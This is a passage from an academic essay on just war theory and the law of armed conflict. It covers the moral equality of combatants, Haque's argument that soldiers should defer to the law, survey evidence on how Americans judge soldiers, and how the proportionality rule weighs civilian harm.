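Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, argued that this convention is "deadly serious". Without any convention, deliberately killing anyone is murder. The laws of war make an exception for killing combatants. States could have drawn its limits elsewhere, for example by including munitions workers, but deliberately killing anyone outside the exception is still murder. If both sides abandoned the convention, they would lose their permission to kill soldiers, not gain permission to attack everyone.

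This removes the comparison with traffic rules, but the exception remains a difficulty. A revisionist can agree that killing is murder unless something justifies it, yet deny that an agreement between governments could justify an invader killing a defender.

Waldron (2018), in *Deep Morality and the Laws of War*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on that justification. Soldiers have to apply these laws amid fear, confusion and violence, so the laws need technical rules that may make little sense to a philosopher. The laws are also fragile, and critics may weaken them without putting anything workable in their place. Waldron urges the utmost caution, and notes that McMahan himself doesn't think his moral criticism necessarily leads to legal reforms.

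McMahan can answer that keeping quiet also does harm, since he thinks belief in the moral equality of combatants helps governments start unjust wars. Waldron's warning is more persuasive about civilians, because an army that doubted their immunity could start killing them immediately. A soldier who doubted his permission to kill enemy soldiers might instead refuse to fight.

### Whatever rules work best

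Rule-consequentialists would settle these questions by asking which rules have the best results if people generally follow them. In war, the answer might be simple rules that ban aggression, protect civilians and prisoners, and let all combatants fight one another. Law and morality would then coincide, because the rules of both would be chosen to reduce the number of wars and the harm they do.

McMahan asks how such a theory would measure harm, including whether states may favour their own people and whether harm to the innocent counts for more than harm to the guilty. If it does, the theory needs an account of innocence, which brings back the principles of liability it was meant to replace. He also asks why people would lose their ordinary rights when a war begins. If a separate morality took over at that moment, one might have to know whether a border clash counted as a war before saying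 whether a killing was murder. McMahan thinks it makes sense for a legal system to work this way, but finds it hard to believe that basic morality does.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan partly defends the idea that what is morally right in war depends on which rules work. Rubin (2019), in *The Institutionalised Morality of War*, explains Buchanan's view that some moral norms are valid only alongside suitable institutions. For example, leaders tend to exaggerate distant threats, which is a strong reason not to let them start preventive wars. But such a war might sometimes be permissible if states first had to satisfy a well-designed international procedure. McMahan could accept this example and still say that the principle against imposing unjustified risks hasn't changed, because the institutions change only how large the risks are.

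Shue also denies that war has a separate basic morality. In *Do We Need a "Morality of War"?* (2008) he argued that only the circumstances of war are special, and that its rules should stay as close to ordinary morality as those circumstances allow. That is not very close, because armies at war kill and maim large numbers of people who have done little or nothing to lose their rights. Shue thinks principles that soldiers could follow only if they knew who was liable to attack are not principles for war. He therefore doesn't regard rules that bind both sides equally as an inferior version of a truer morality of war.

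Some soldiers do know enough to judge whether their side's war is just, though. An SS officer who helped stage the attack at Gleiwitz knew who had started the war. Shue can reply that rules have to serve the millions of people who weren't there. This is a good argument for giving everyone the same rules, but it doesn't show that the officer was morally permitted to shoot Poles.

### Necessity instead of rights

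Dill and Shue think that Walzer and McMahan are both mistaken in trying to explain the rules of war by asking who has kept their rights and who has lost them. Dill and Shue believe that war makes it impossible to treat people according to their individual rights, and that rules presented as doing so are therefore either hypocritical or unworkable.

They offer several reasons:

- Soldiers usually can't know what the people they are shooting at have done.
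- A person either is or isn't above McMahan's threshold for liability, but injuries range from a scratch to paralysis. Dill and Shue ask what fault in joining a war could make it appropriate for a soldier to go home a quadriplegic.
- War is a confrontation between groups, and people suffer in it as members of those groups. Dill and Shue suspect that even if every combatant suffered exactly the harm that his own conduct made him liable to, some of the harm in a war would be left over.

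The argument about injuries is weaker than it seems, because McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If a woman can stop a murderer only with a shot that paralyses him, he is liable to that injury whether or not he deserves it. The argument is stronger for a soldier who loses his legs to a shell while asleep behind the lines, if injuring him does little to protect anyone from attack.

Dill and Shue give a separate argument for why the two sides should have the same rules. They doubt that a court of the kind McMahan wants would be enough, because even soldiers who believed its ruling might keep fighting, knowing that their own state could punish them sooner than the court could. They accept that better institutions could remove this obstacle, so on equality between the two sides they are closer to McMahan than they first appear. But they think the obstacle to rules based on individual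 rights is permanent.

Dill and Shue would base the rules on military necessity instead. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive bullets, states agreed that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. From this Dill and Shue take what they call the St Petersburg assumption, that a state can win by defeating those forces. Soldiers may then use only the violence this requires. They may attack a conscript guarding a bridge even if he is morally innocent, but not the financier who pays for an invasion, however guilty he is. Dill and Shue don't claim that the conscript's death is morally justified.

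Dill and Shue concede that a strict morality of individual rights would require most combatants in most wars to stop fighting. A revisionist may welcome that conclusion, at least for unjust combatants. Dill and Shue reply that many soldiers will fight anyway, often because they sincerely believe in their cause, and that these soldiers need rules they can follow. That seems right, but it leaves open whether any of them should be fighting.

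In *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, Dill describes a wider problem in which states at war face three conflicting demands. The law requires them to follow a logic of sufficiency, limiting attacks to what is enough to defeat the enemy's forces. Strategists prefer efficiency, which might mean attacking whatever would end the war soonest. According to Dill, people across cultures expect only those who are morally liable to be killed in war, a standard that is entirely impracticable. A state that obeys the law will therefore disappoint its strategists and many of its citizens.

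### When human rights law should take over

In later work, Dill made individual rights the standard for judging the law. *Towards a Moral Division of Labour between IHL and IHRL* (Dill, 2020) compares the law of armed conflict with international human rights law, which also protects people in peacetime. Human rights law lets officials kill in only a few situations, such as defending someone against an imminent threat of death. These generally don't include killing civilians in a proportionate attack on a military target. Dill thinks that, at first sight, this makes human rights law morally better.

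Human rights law would not necessarily work better in war. Dill gives the law two moral tasks, to guide people towards what they morally ought to do as often as possible and to protect people's rights as fully as possible in the outcome. These tasks can conflict, because when soldiers can't tell what is right, or know but won't do it, a rule that departs from morality may lead to fewer rights violations than one that matches it.

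Dill therefore proposes that human rights law should govern police operations. It should also govern short clashes between states, provided that both sides apply it as if their own aims were lawful and the enemy's violence were not. If the invading platoon had crossed the border for a single afternoon, its soldiers would have to treat a sleeping sentry much as police treat a sleeping suspect, and capture him if they could. Dill thinks that in protracted fighting this kind of human rights law still guides each soldier better, but that the law of armed conflict leads to fewer violations overall. She would therefore let the law of armed conflict alone govern protracted fighting, though she calls it "far from morally ideal".

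The International Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the human right not to be killed arbitrarily continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. On that view, an attack that complies with the law of armed conflict doesn't violate human rights law. Dill replies that a killing can comply with the law of armed conflict and still be arbitrary, because arbitrariness includes injustice, and nobody has considered what each civilian who dies is due.

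Her proposal also has a practical weakness. Soldiers who cross a border at the start of a war don't know how long the fighting will last, so they might have to change rules in the middle of a campaign, when they are most frightened. Waldron's concern that people be able to apply the law under fire counts against such a change.

### What Americans think of soldiers

Walzer derived the moral equality of combatants from judgments he thought people shared, so it matters to his theory whether they share them. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this with a representative sample of 750 American adults. Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, gave each person one of five invented news stories about a war between Eastland and Westria. In every story, Eastland's troops killed 500 Westrian soldiers at a military base. Stanford News' *In a war perceived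 as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019) describes the stories and gives most of these results:

| What the story described | Respondents' judgments of Eastland's soldiers |
|---|---|
| Volunteers in an unprovoked invasion | 22% said they acted ethically; 56.9% favoured prison and 40.6% execution |
| Volunteers in a counterattack after Westria invaded | 62.8% said they acted ethically |
| Unwilling conscripts in an unprovoked invasion | 21.8% favoured execution |
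| Volunteers in an unprovoked invasion who also massacred civilians | 73.1% favoured prison and 49.6% execution; 18.5% wanted no punishment |
| Volunteers in a counterattack who also massacred civilians | 43% wanted no punishment |

The first two rows count against Walzer, since the soldiers in both did the same thing to the same kind of base. The margin of error was four percentage points for the whole sample. If the five groups were about equal in size, the margin for each was around eight points, so chance can't explain a gap of 41 points. The respondents also understood the story. When asked about it afterwards, 84 per cent answered correctly at the first attempt, and the others had to read it again.

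The results are uncomfortable for revisionists too. McMahan doesn't want to execute soldiers for fighting in an unjust war, and no revisionist thinks a just cause excuses shooting the wives and children of enemy soldiers. Sagan and Valentino conclude that putting revisionist principles into the laws of war would reinforce dangerous intuitions. This is a reason to keep the legal rules the same for both sides, which McMahan already accepts, but it doesn't support Walzer's claim that the soldiers are morally equal.

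Walzer criticises more than the survey's use of the word "ethically". He objects that the stories made it certain which side was in the wrong, while real soldiers usually hear from their own leaders that their war is just. Because the respondents had no stake in Eastland or Westria, nothing prompted them to imagine themselves in the soldiers' place. Walzer thinks moral judgment in war depends on reciprocity. He recalls a camp for German prisoners near his home town in Pennsylvania in the 1940s. Nobody he knew thought the captors were too lenient, probably because they were thinking of Americans held prisoner.

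He would first ask Americans to suppose that their country's war in Vietnam was unjust, then ask how the North Vietnamese should have treated captured Americans, and only after that ask how Americans should have treated North Vietnamese prisoners. He cites a 1941 British survey as evidence for reciprocity. Support for bombing German cities was 75 per cent in places that had never been bombed but 45 per cent in hard-hit places such as London.

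Walzer's complaint about the wording is fair, but his own questions wouldn't test the moral equality of combatants. Someone can think a prisoner wronged the people he killed and still want his captors to feed him and send him home. The British figures suggest sympathy with people under bombardment, though Londoners differed from people in unbombed towns in other ways.

Robert Keohane, another political scientist, questioned the survey's validity and how far its results generalise in *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), and urged researchers to replicate it before drawing broad conclusions. No direct replication seems to have followed, but separate experiments found a similar pattern. Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality* reports that most participants endorsed equality between combatants in the abstract. When they judged particular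 soldiers, however, they were more lenient towards those on the just side, even for the same actions. Walzer may therefore be right that people accept the principle but wrong about how they judge particular cases.

Other surveys asked Americans about the use of force by their own country. Sagan and Valentino's *Not Just a War Theory* (2018) found them less willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians when destroying a target would bring less military advantage. Most would also risk some American soldiers to save more foreign civilians, but their judgments were heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers.

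Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, surveyed 3,000 Americans to see how they traded off military aims, moral principles and the demands of international law. In their survey, only the aim of minimising American military casualties outweighed both law and morality. But Americans don't seem to care only about results. In a newer article with Emily Myers, which the Blavatnik School of Government describes in *How local consent affects US support military interventions*, Dill and Schubiger suggest that Americans believe on principle that a state needs people's consent before it uses force on their behalf.

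These numbers cannot show whether the platoon wronged the men in the trench, because a majority can be mistaken, and this one came from a single country and mostly judged wars in which it had nothing to lose. The findings do weaken any argument for moral equality that relies on everyone already believing in it. They bear differently on Benbaji and Statman's argument, which requires states and soldiers to have accepted the rules, whatever civilians think of Eastland. Walzer suggested surveying combat veterans, professional officers and former prisoners of war, and their answers would be better evidence of whether soldiers accept such a contract.

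## The view that the law helps soldiers do what morality requires

Adil Haque, an American legal scholar, defends the same rules for both armies without relying on a contract between them. In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he agrees with McMahan that the German infantryman wrongs the young Pole. But he thinks both men have moral reasons to follow the law of armed conflict, because each will do less wrong by following it than by deciding for himself whom to kill.

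Haque thinks most defenders of equal rules have overlooked the question of why an individual soldier should obey them. If the rules reduce the suffering in war, governments have a good reason to adopt them. But a soldier who sees a chance to shorten the war by breaking a rule can fairly ask why he should follow it. Jonathan Parry and Daniel Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, describe this as the difference between justifying an institution and showing that it has authority over a particular person.

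### Raz's test for legitimate authority

Raz's argument that people must be able to identify law from social facts alone assumes only that law is capable of having authority. His test for whether it has authority is the normal justification thesis. On this thesis, an authority's directives bind a person who is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting and following the directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Philosophers call this the service conception of authority. An authority can serve people by knowing more than they do, saving them the effort of working things out, coordinating them, or keeping their vices and biases out of the decision.

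Suppose a tired nurse who works out drug doses in her head gets one in fifty wrong, while the hospital's printed chart is wrong for one patient in five hundred. She can't tell in advance which patients the chart is wrong for. If she overrode the chart whenever her own answer differed, she would be back to one mistake in fifty. So she should follow the chart every time, even though it will occasionally be wrong when she is right.

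### One set of rules for two armies

Haque thinks soldiers are in the nurse's position when they judge who is liable to attack. They know little about the people in front of them. Fear, hatred and prejudice also lead them to overestimate their enemies' guilt and underestimate their own chance of error.

Suppose soldiers defending their country meet a hundred enemy civilians, five of whom have contributed enough to the invasion to be liable to be killed. Soldiers who judged for themselves might shoot twenty people, only four of them liable. Soldiers who followed the rule of distinction would shoot none, sparing five liable people but avoiding sixteen wrongful killings. These figures are invented, but Haque's argument depends only on liable civilians being few and hard to identify.

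The law lets the defenders attack enemy soldiers generally, although Haque doesn't think all of them are morally liable. In a 2014 article with the same title as his book, he argued that people become liable by taking a direct part in hostilities or assuming a continuous combat function, at least if their cause is unjust. A ship's cook may have done neither. Haque thinks such soldiers are uncommon and hard to recognise, so the defenders still do better morally by following the general rule, though they should spare a soldier whose role is obviously harmless. Lazar's figures for an aircraft carrier cast doubt on whether such soldiers are uncommon.

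The invaders have no morally legitimate targets, but Haque argues that the law can help them too, because some of the wrongs they might commit are worse than others. Like Lazar, he thinks it is worse to kill innocent civilians than innocent soldiers, partly because soldiers have made themselves targets, often to draw fire away from civilians. Invaders who obey the law therefore fight "if not permissibly, then less wrongfully" than they otherwise would.

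Haque rejects the common idea that law has authority in war because it coordinates people, since armies compete and each can spare civilians whether or not the other does. His account does not depend on what the enemy does, so it avoids the problem that arises for Mavrodes's convention when the enemy abandons it.

### Whether the law licenses killing

McMahan concludes that the law permits what morality forbids. Haque replies that the law of armed conflict merely fails to prohibit the German's shot. He uses Raz's distinction between a weak permission, which exists whenever no rule forbids an act, and a strong permission, which a rule grants. On Haque's reading, the German has only a weak permission, plus immunity from prosecution by his enemies. The law doesn't justify the shot, so much of the supposed conflict with morality disappears.

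Haque defended this reading in a 2016 Just Security post, *The Laws of War*. A pilot who launches an airstrike without his commander's approval faces a court martial even if the strike complies with the law of armed conflict. A speed limit of 75 miles per hour doesn't permit a drunk driver to drive at 70. An invasion violates the UN Charter, so Haque thinks it would be incoherent for international law to authorise the violence that makes it up.

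Charles Kels, a US Air Force lawyer, objected in Just Security's *Letter to the Editor* that soldiers do have a legal authorisation to fight, "the right to participate directly in hostilities" in Article 43(2). Haque answered in Just Security's *A Right to Fight?* that this right is only a limited immunity from the enemy's criminal law, like the diplomatic immunity that stops a court from fining an ambassador for speeding. A general who directs a war of aggression has the same right but can still be prosecuted for the international crime of aggression. Haque also cites the disclaimer about aggression in the preamble to Protocol I.

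Kels compared war to ice hockey, where players may do things that would be assault elsewhere. Haque replied that ordinary criminal law governs the rink too, and excuses the players because they consented. In a second letter to Just Security, Kels pointed out that courts have also considered the customs of the game. His more serious complaint was that Haque presents what the law should be as what it is, when states and scholars have almost universally understood the law to permit attacks on enemy soldiers.

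The wording of Article 43(2) favours Kels. Drafters who wanted only an immunity could have written that captors may not punish combatants for fighting. But Haque's reading of the article as only an immunity explains what it does for a captured soldier, and fits better with the ban on aggression. A positivist would ask how states understand the article, and the long practice of treating enemy soldiers as lawful targets supports Kels.

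If the law of armed conflict authorises nothing, other laws can forbid what it does not prohibit. Haque thinks soldiers who kill an unarmed fighter they could safely have captured may violate human rights law without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. Similarly, a driver can keep to the speed limit and signal every turn but still drive recklessly. Kels feared that such limits would confuse soldiers about whom they may attack, but Haque notes that armed forces already order their troops not to kill fighters they can safely capture.

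In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that a country whose aggression kills people violates their right to life. This supports Haque's view, although it concerns the responsibility of states, not individual soldiers. Haque's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a 2019 piece on Turkey, aggression and the right to life, which a judge of the European Court of Human Rights cited in 2021.

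In *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, Christopher Finlay (2019) thinks that even if Haque is right about the treaties, Haque has left out the state. German law obliged a conscript to fight in 1939, and Finlay assumes that a duty to do something implies permission to do it. International law lets states raise armies and bind their soldiers to obey. Finlay concludes that international law weakly permits states to give their soldiers a strong permission. *The Facilitative Function of Jus in Bello* (Lieblich 2019) also questions whether the law is purely prohibitive.

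A duty under German law can't by itself make an act permissible under international law, as Hitler's order to kill captured commandos shows. But Finlay is right that no rule of international law required the ordinary conscript to refuse to fight. The Charter applies to states, and few countries let soldiers opt out of a particular war. Haque's reading may therefore remove the contradiction between law and morality, but it leaves a large difference between them. The German conscript had a moral duty not to shoot, but international law imposed no such duty on him, and German law required him to obey orders.

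Haque himself thinks soldiers who fight an unjust war act impermissibly, though it may be unfair to blame or punish them. He also thinks it would be "a noble lie" to tell soldiers that whatever the law of armed conflict does not prohibit is morally permissible.

### How sure an attacker must be

Haque also wants lawyers to interpret the law so that it gives soldiers better moral guidance. In his 2019 article *Indeterminacy in the Law of Armed Conflict*, he argues that the law's purpose is to protect people and objects as far as practically possible without making it impossible to use the armed force that other rules of international law authorise. Military lawyers often describe the purpose instead as a balance between humanity and military necessity. As evidence for his view, Haque cites the law's recurring pattern of general protections with limited exceptions, which would support reading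 an unclear exception narrowly. His approach resembles Dworkin's method, since he looks for a purpose that fits the existing rules and also makes moral sense of them.

In an earlier chapter, *Laws for War*, Haque (2015) distinguished between killings that are permissible given all the facts, given the available evidence, and given what the soldier believes. He proposed reading the rules so that every lawful killing is permissible in at least one of these senses. That proposal is too ambitious where an invader knows that his war is unjust. Haque's later book makes the more modest claim that such an invader will act less wrongfully if he obeys the rules.

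The interpretation matters most when soldiers don't know who they are aiming at, because Article 50(1) leaves open how much doubt makes a person count as a civilian. Haque (2012) writes in *Killing in the Fog of War* that leading states and scholars have adopted a "Balancing Approach", under which the certainty a soldier needs depends on the military and humanitarian stakes.

A simple version shows what is wrong with this. Let *p* be the probability that a man is a fighter, and suppose that sparing a fighter leads to *b* other deaths on average. The expected number of deaths is 1 − *p* civilians if the soldier shoots and *p* × *b* people if he holds fire. If all these lives count equally, shooting looks better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *b*). If sparing a fighter would lead to one death, the soldier may shoot only if he thinks the man is probably a fighter. If it would lead to nine,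 he may shoot once *p* passes 10 per cent, even though the man is almost 90 per cent likely to be a civilian.

Haque rejects the Balancing Approach. He thinks the attacker needs a reasonable belief that the person is a legitimate target, and that the rule of distinction is best understood as prohibiting killing civilians through recklessness or negligence as well as deliberately. The service conception helps explain why, since a balancing rule relies on the soldier's estimate of the harm that would follow from holding fire, and fear distorts that estimate. If a frightened sentry thinks that sparing a man will lead to nine deaths when it would really lead to one, the formula lowers his threshold for shooting from 50 per cent to 10.

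"Reasonable" is still an evaluative term, and it doesn't give a programmer a number. It may also seem to make the law less helpful to soldiers, since a soldier who has to reason morally about what the law requires is using his own judgment again. Haque can answer that lawyers should do most of this reasoning beforehand, because he thinks it is their job to turn the law into rules of engagement that ordinary soldiers can apply. A soldier at a roadblock could then follow an order about warning shots without deciding what "reasonable" means. In his 2014 article, Haque even suggests there may be good moral reasons to want laws of war that people can identify without moral argument.

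### Whether soldiers could follow a better rule

In 2019, the journal *Ethics* published a symposium on Haque's book, with articles by Parry and Viehoff, Finlay, Kimberly Kessler Ferzan and Helen Frowe. Haque (2019) responded in *Reply to Parry and Viehoff, Finlay, Ferzan, and Frowe*, which discusses the law's authority, its relation to morality, killing under uncertainty and the targeting of civilians.

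Parry and Viehoff accept that an authority can bind people by helping them act better, but they think Haque has compared the law with too few alternatives. In one example, an ambulance driver gets overexcited at high speed and endangers pedestrians. He is less dangerous if he obeys a radio controller who sends him down quieter streets. He is less dangerous still if he listens to soothing music on headphones, but then he can't hear the controller. Parry and Viehoff conclude that the controller's directions don't bind him, even if he is too lazy to put the headphones on. In the same way, they think the law binds soldiers only if it is better than any other policy the soldiers could manage to follow, given their weaknesses.

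Soldiers with a just cause might do better to spare civilians except those who seem clearly liable. Of the hundred civilians in the earlier example, they might shoot three who are liable and one who is not. That is one more wrongful killing than under the law, but stopping the three liable civilians might save many innocent people. Parry and Viehoff think such exceptions become more attractive if liability is common among recognisable groups, such as workers in war industries. Haque's account of civilian liability is much narrower, and Frowe criticises it in the symposium.

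However, this policy has a problem that Dean's headphones do not. The headphones work no matter how excited he gets, but an exception for clear cases relies on the same frightened soldiers to decide which cases are clear. The exception might still work if commanders with good intelligence made that decision from a distance.

For unjust combatants, Parry and Viehoff suggest a rule against attacking civilians unless the alternative is attacking a much larger number of soldiers. Even if killing one innocent civilian is worse than killing one innocent soldier, it isn't necessarily worse than killing a hundred innocent soldiers. They argue that this rule would be no harder to apply than the proportionality rule, because soldiers would only have to tell civilians from combatants and compare numbers. But the numbers would be guesses about how many people would die if the attack did not happen, so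 a government that wanted to bomb a city could easily produce an estimate that justified it. Defenders of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima made a similar argument, and their estimates of how many soldiers' lives it saved differed wildly.

Two further objections are harder to answer. First, Haque's argument shows at most that soldiers should follow a rule with a certain content, and they would have the same reason to follow it if no state had made it law. Second, it would be a remarkable coincidence if one set of rules were the best guide for both armies, given how different their moral positions are.

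Parry and Viehoff suggest repairing the argument by restoring something close to the coordination that Haque rejected. Each side may spare the other's civilians partly to encourage the other to do the same. A public rule helps both sides signal this restraint because it applies to both and both recognise it as law. But the case for obeying then depends partly on the enemy's conduct, and it gives a soldier whose enemy is already killing civilians little reason to obey. Haque's argument still applies to that soldier, so the two arguments are probably stronger together than either is alone.

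Parry and Viehoff also think that the law could be worth having even if it lacks authority over many soldiers. If Dean won't use his headphones, the controller should go on giving him directions. Likewise, if soldiers who ignored the law would behave worse, it may be good for them to believe that the law binds them. That would justify keeping the law but wouldn't give a soldier a reason to obey it, which is why Haque looked beyond the consequences.

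### Soldiers who should not be fighting

In advising invaders, Haque seems to overlook their best option, which is to stop fighting. Parry and Viehoff imagine a private and a general who both wrongly believe their war is just. The private will kill fewer people if he attacks only the enemy soldiers the general selects than if he chooses for himself. On Haque's account, the private apparently has a duty to obey, although he also has a duty not to kill any of those soldiers.

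Parry and Viehoff defend Haque on this point. They describe Bella, a lifeguard who skipped the training session about a hidden sandbank. Three swimmers are drowning, and she could have saved them all if she had known where the sandbank was. A local expert can direct her to two of them, but the third will drown. She should follow his directions, yet she still wrongs the third swimmer and owes compensation for her failure. By the same reasoning, an invader who follows the law chooses the least bad course given his mistake. He still violates the rights of the people he kills, who may defend themselves against him.

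Haque's claim that the law of armed conflict only prohibits also helps here. The law doesn't order anyone to fight, so a soldier can comply with every targeting rule by refusing to go. But it gives him no guidance on whether to fight, which is the most important choice he faces, and his government may threaten him with prison for choosing rightly. Haque thinks the law of armed conflict has to share its moral task with the rules on resorting to war, human rights law, sound rules of engagement and moral considerations that nobody can codify.

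### Soldiers who know better

A nurse who knows the chart is wrong about a particular drug shouldn't follow it. Raz's theory allows such exceptions, and Haque says soldiers should not defer to their superiors when an order is clearly immoral or when important new information has emerged. So may a sniper shoot the financier if he has good evidence that this would end the invasion?

A soldier whose better information leads him to hold fire usually does not break the law of armed conflict, because its targeting rules never require him to kill. The case is harder when he wants to kill someone the law protects. Haque can reply that many snipers would feel equally certain and most would be mistaken, so this sniper should distrust his certainty. That reply works if he has only a strong feeling, but not if he has reliable documents that the others lack. The service conception then seems to leave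 him free to shoot, unless his example would encourage others with worse evidence to do the same.

Finlay suggests that the leaders of a just side could write a special rule for a particular conflict instead of leaving such decisions to each soldier. In Rwanda in 1994, killers used census and travel data from government officials to find their victims. Finlay thinks attacks on some of those officials, and on mayors and prefects who helped coordinate the massacres, could have been morally discriminate. Rebels defending the victims might have needed such attacks, although a stronger UN force might not have needed them.

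That is a serious case for an exception, but Rwanda also gives a strong reason not to let leaders make one. The organisers of the genocide told their followers that Tutsi civilians were accomplices of the rebel army.

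## Whether applying the proportionality rule takes moral judgment

Haque wants lawyers to do most of the moral reasoning in advance and give soldiers orders they can simply apply. Proportionality is the hardest rule to treat this way, because deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" means weighing it against military advantage, and no common unit measures both.

The proportionality rule is a good test of positivism against moral grounding. If a commander can learn from treaties, manuals and past practice how many civilian deaths are too many, "excessive" is no harder for a positivist to explain than any other legal term. If she has to judge for herself what the lives are worth, a believer in moral grounding can say that morality was already part of the law. A positivist can reply that the law requires her to make a moral judgment but doesn't contain the answer.

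### What counts as excessive

Gillard (2018), in a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial. Applying it is harder. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY wrote that the rule often requires comparing "unlike quantities and values".

The committee thought some cases were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that the people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Nobody needs a common unit of measurement to reach these answers, or to see that a child's life matters more than a scratched car.

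In harder cases, it matters how strictly "excessive" is read. It could mean that the harm outweighs the advantage by any amount, or by a wide margin. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol adds that incidental civilian losses should never be extensive, whatever the advantage. Many military lawyers reply that the treaty's word is "excessive", not "extensive", and that a great enough advantage can justify extensive losses.

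The Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for conviction than the proportionality rule sets for a violation. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* points out that the Statute's drafters added the word "clearly" before "excessive". A commander can therefore break the rule without committing a crime that the court could try.

### The reasonable commander

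Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, so courts use the standard of a reasonable person. The best-known version comes from the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

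One of the incidents was the shelling of a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. The crowd of about 200 included soldiers, but the judges thought that attacking a crowd with so many children would clearly have been excessive even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers.

Most of the Galić test is about information. It stops a court from using hindsight and a commander from pleading ignorance of something he could easily have found out. But the test still uses the word "excessive" without defining it.

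The committee on the NATO bombing thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative values, and that commanders from different armies might also disagree in close cases. It suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander".

That phrase could describe what commanders do or what they ought to do. If it describes what they do, a court can study orders, manuals and testimony to find out how much civilian harm experienced officers accept for a given advantage, and condemn anyone who accepts far more. A positivist would accept that reading. But the standard would then become more permissive whenever military practice did. If every army came to accept fifty civilian deaths to kill one rifleman, the rule would no longer count that many deaths as excessive.

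Courts usually treat "reasonable" as a standard that common practice can fall short of. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tugs did not yet generally carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting precautions. By the same reasoning, a reasonable commander gives civilian lives the weight they ought to have, whatever most commanders do.

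On that understanding, the committee needed a reason to prefer the commander to the human rights lawyer. Commanders know more about what a strike will achieve, so it makes sense to trust their forecasts, but it doesn't follow that they are better judges of how much a stranger's life should count. Since the committee expected the two to weigh the same harm differently, choosing one of them partly decides whether a strike is judged proportionate.

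### A strike on a rocket launcher

Suppose an army wants to bomb a rocket launcher beside an apartment building in enemy territory. The launcher has twenty rockets left, and twelve civilians live in the building. The army can be right or wrong about these facts.

The rest of the estimate is forecasting. Each resident has a three-in-four chance of being at home, and anyone at home has a two-in-three chance of being killed, which gives six expected civilian deaths. Earlier rockets killed two people for every five fired, so the remaining twenty would probably kill eight: six of the army's soldiers and two civilians in a village behind them. The launcher's crew are combatants, so their deaths don't count under the rule.

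Forecasts can be badly wrong. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the trade newsletter Defense Daily, the investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and would have refused if he had known. Smaller errors matter too, because if there is a one-in-four chance that the launcher will drive away before the bomb lands, the strike can be expected to prevent six deaths instead of eight.

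These numbers leave open how much each death counts. Let the life of one of the army's own civilians count as 1, the life of one of its soldiers as *s*, and the life of an enemy civilian as *c*. The expected harm is then 6*c*, and the advantage is 2 + 6*s*. For simplicity, call the harm excessive if it exceeds the advantage.

| Weights | Civilian harm | Advantage | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts the same | 6 | 8 | No |
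| Own soldiers count half | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Enemy civilians count half | 3 | 8 | No |
| Enemy civilians count double, because killing is worse than failing to save | 12 | 8 | Yes |
| The army's cause is unjust, so saving its soldiers counts for nothing | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Own soldiers count half, but a just cause raises the whole advantage by half | 6 | 7.5 | No |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the verdict varies. It also depends on what "excessive" means. If the harm had to be at least double the advantage to count as excessive, the strike would be excessive only when the army's cause was unjust.

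Measuring the advantage in lives is also a choice, since the treaty doesn't require it and destroying the launcher might also open a road. The ICTY committee listed what to count as an unresolved question, along with the period and area over which to measure. If the enemy can replace the launcher overnight, the strike may save far fewer than eight people. The Kupreškić judges had suggested that many doubtful strikes might together be unlawful. The committee answered that a series of lawful strikes does not become a crime merely because there are many of them, and read the judges as referring to an overall comparison of civilian victims with the goals of the campaign.

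The committee also left open how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops in order to spare civilians. Suppose a raiding party could destroy the launcher, but one civilian and two raiders would be expected to die. Compared with the bomb, the raid would save five civilians and lose two soldiers. An army that chose the bomb only to avoid those losses would value each soldier at more than two and a half enemy civilians.

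Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, find that international law gives no clear answer to this question. They describe a dispute over an ethics code written by two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin, who ranked a state's duty to protect its soldiers above its duty to enemy civilians outside its control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same risks for enemy civilians as they would for their own. On their view, if an army would send the raiders when its own citizens lived in the building, it should also send them when enemy civilians live there.

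The law gives both sides the same rules, so the justice of a side's cause is not supposed to affect judgments of proportionality, but in practice officials do invoke it. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that some Israeli officials cited the law of armed conflict in arguing that higher civilian casualties are justifiable when the survival of the state is at stake. Many governments at war believe, or say, that their state's survival is at stake, and an enemy that believes this too can claim the same justification for higher civilian casualties.

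### How the five views would set the weights

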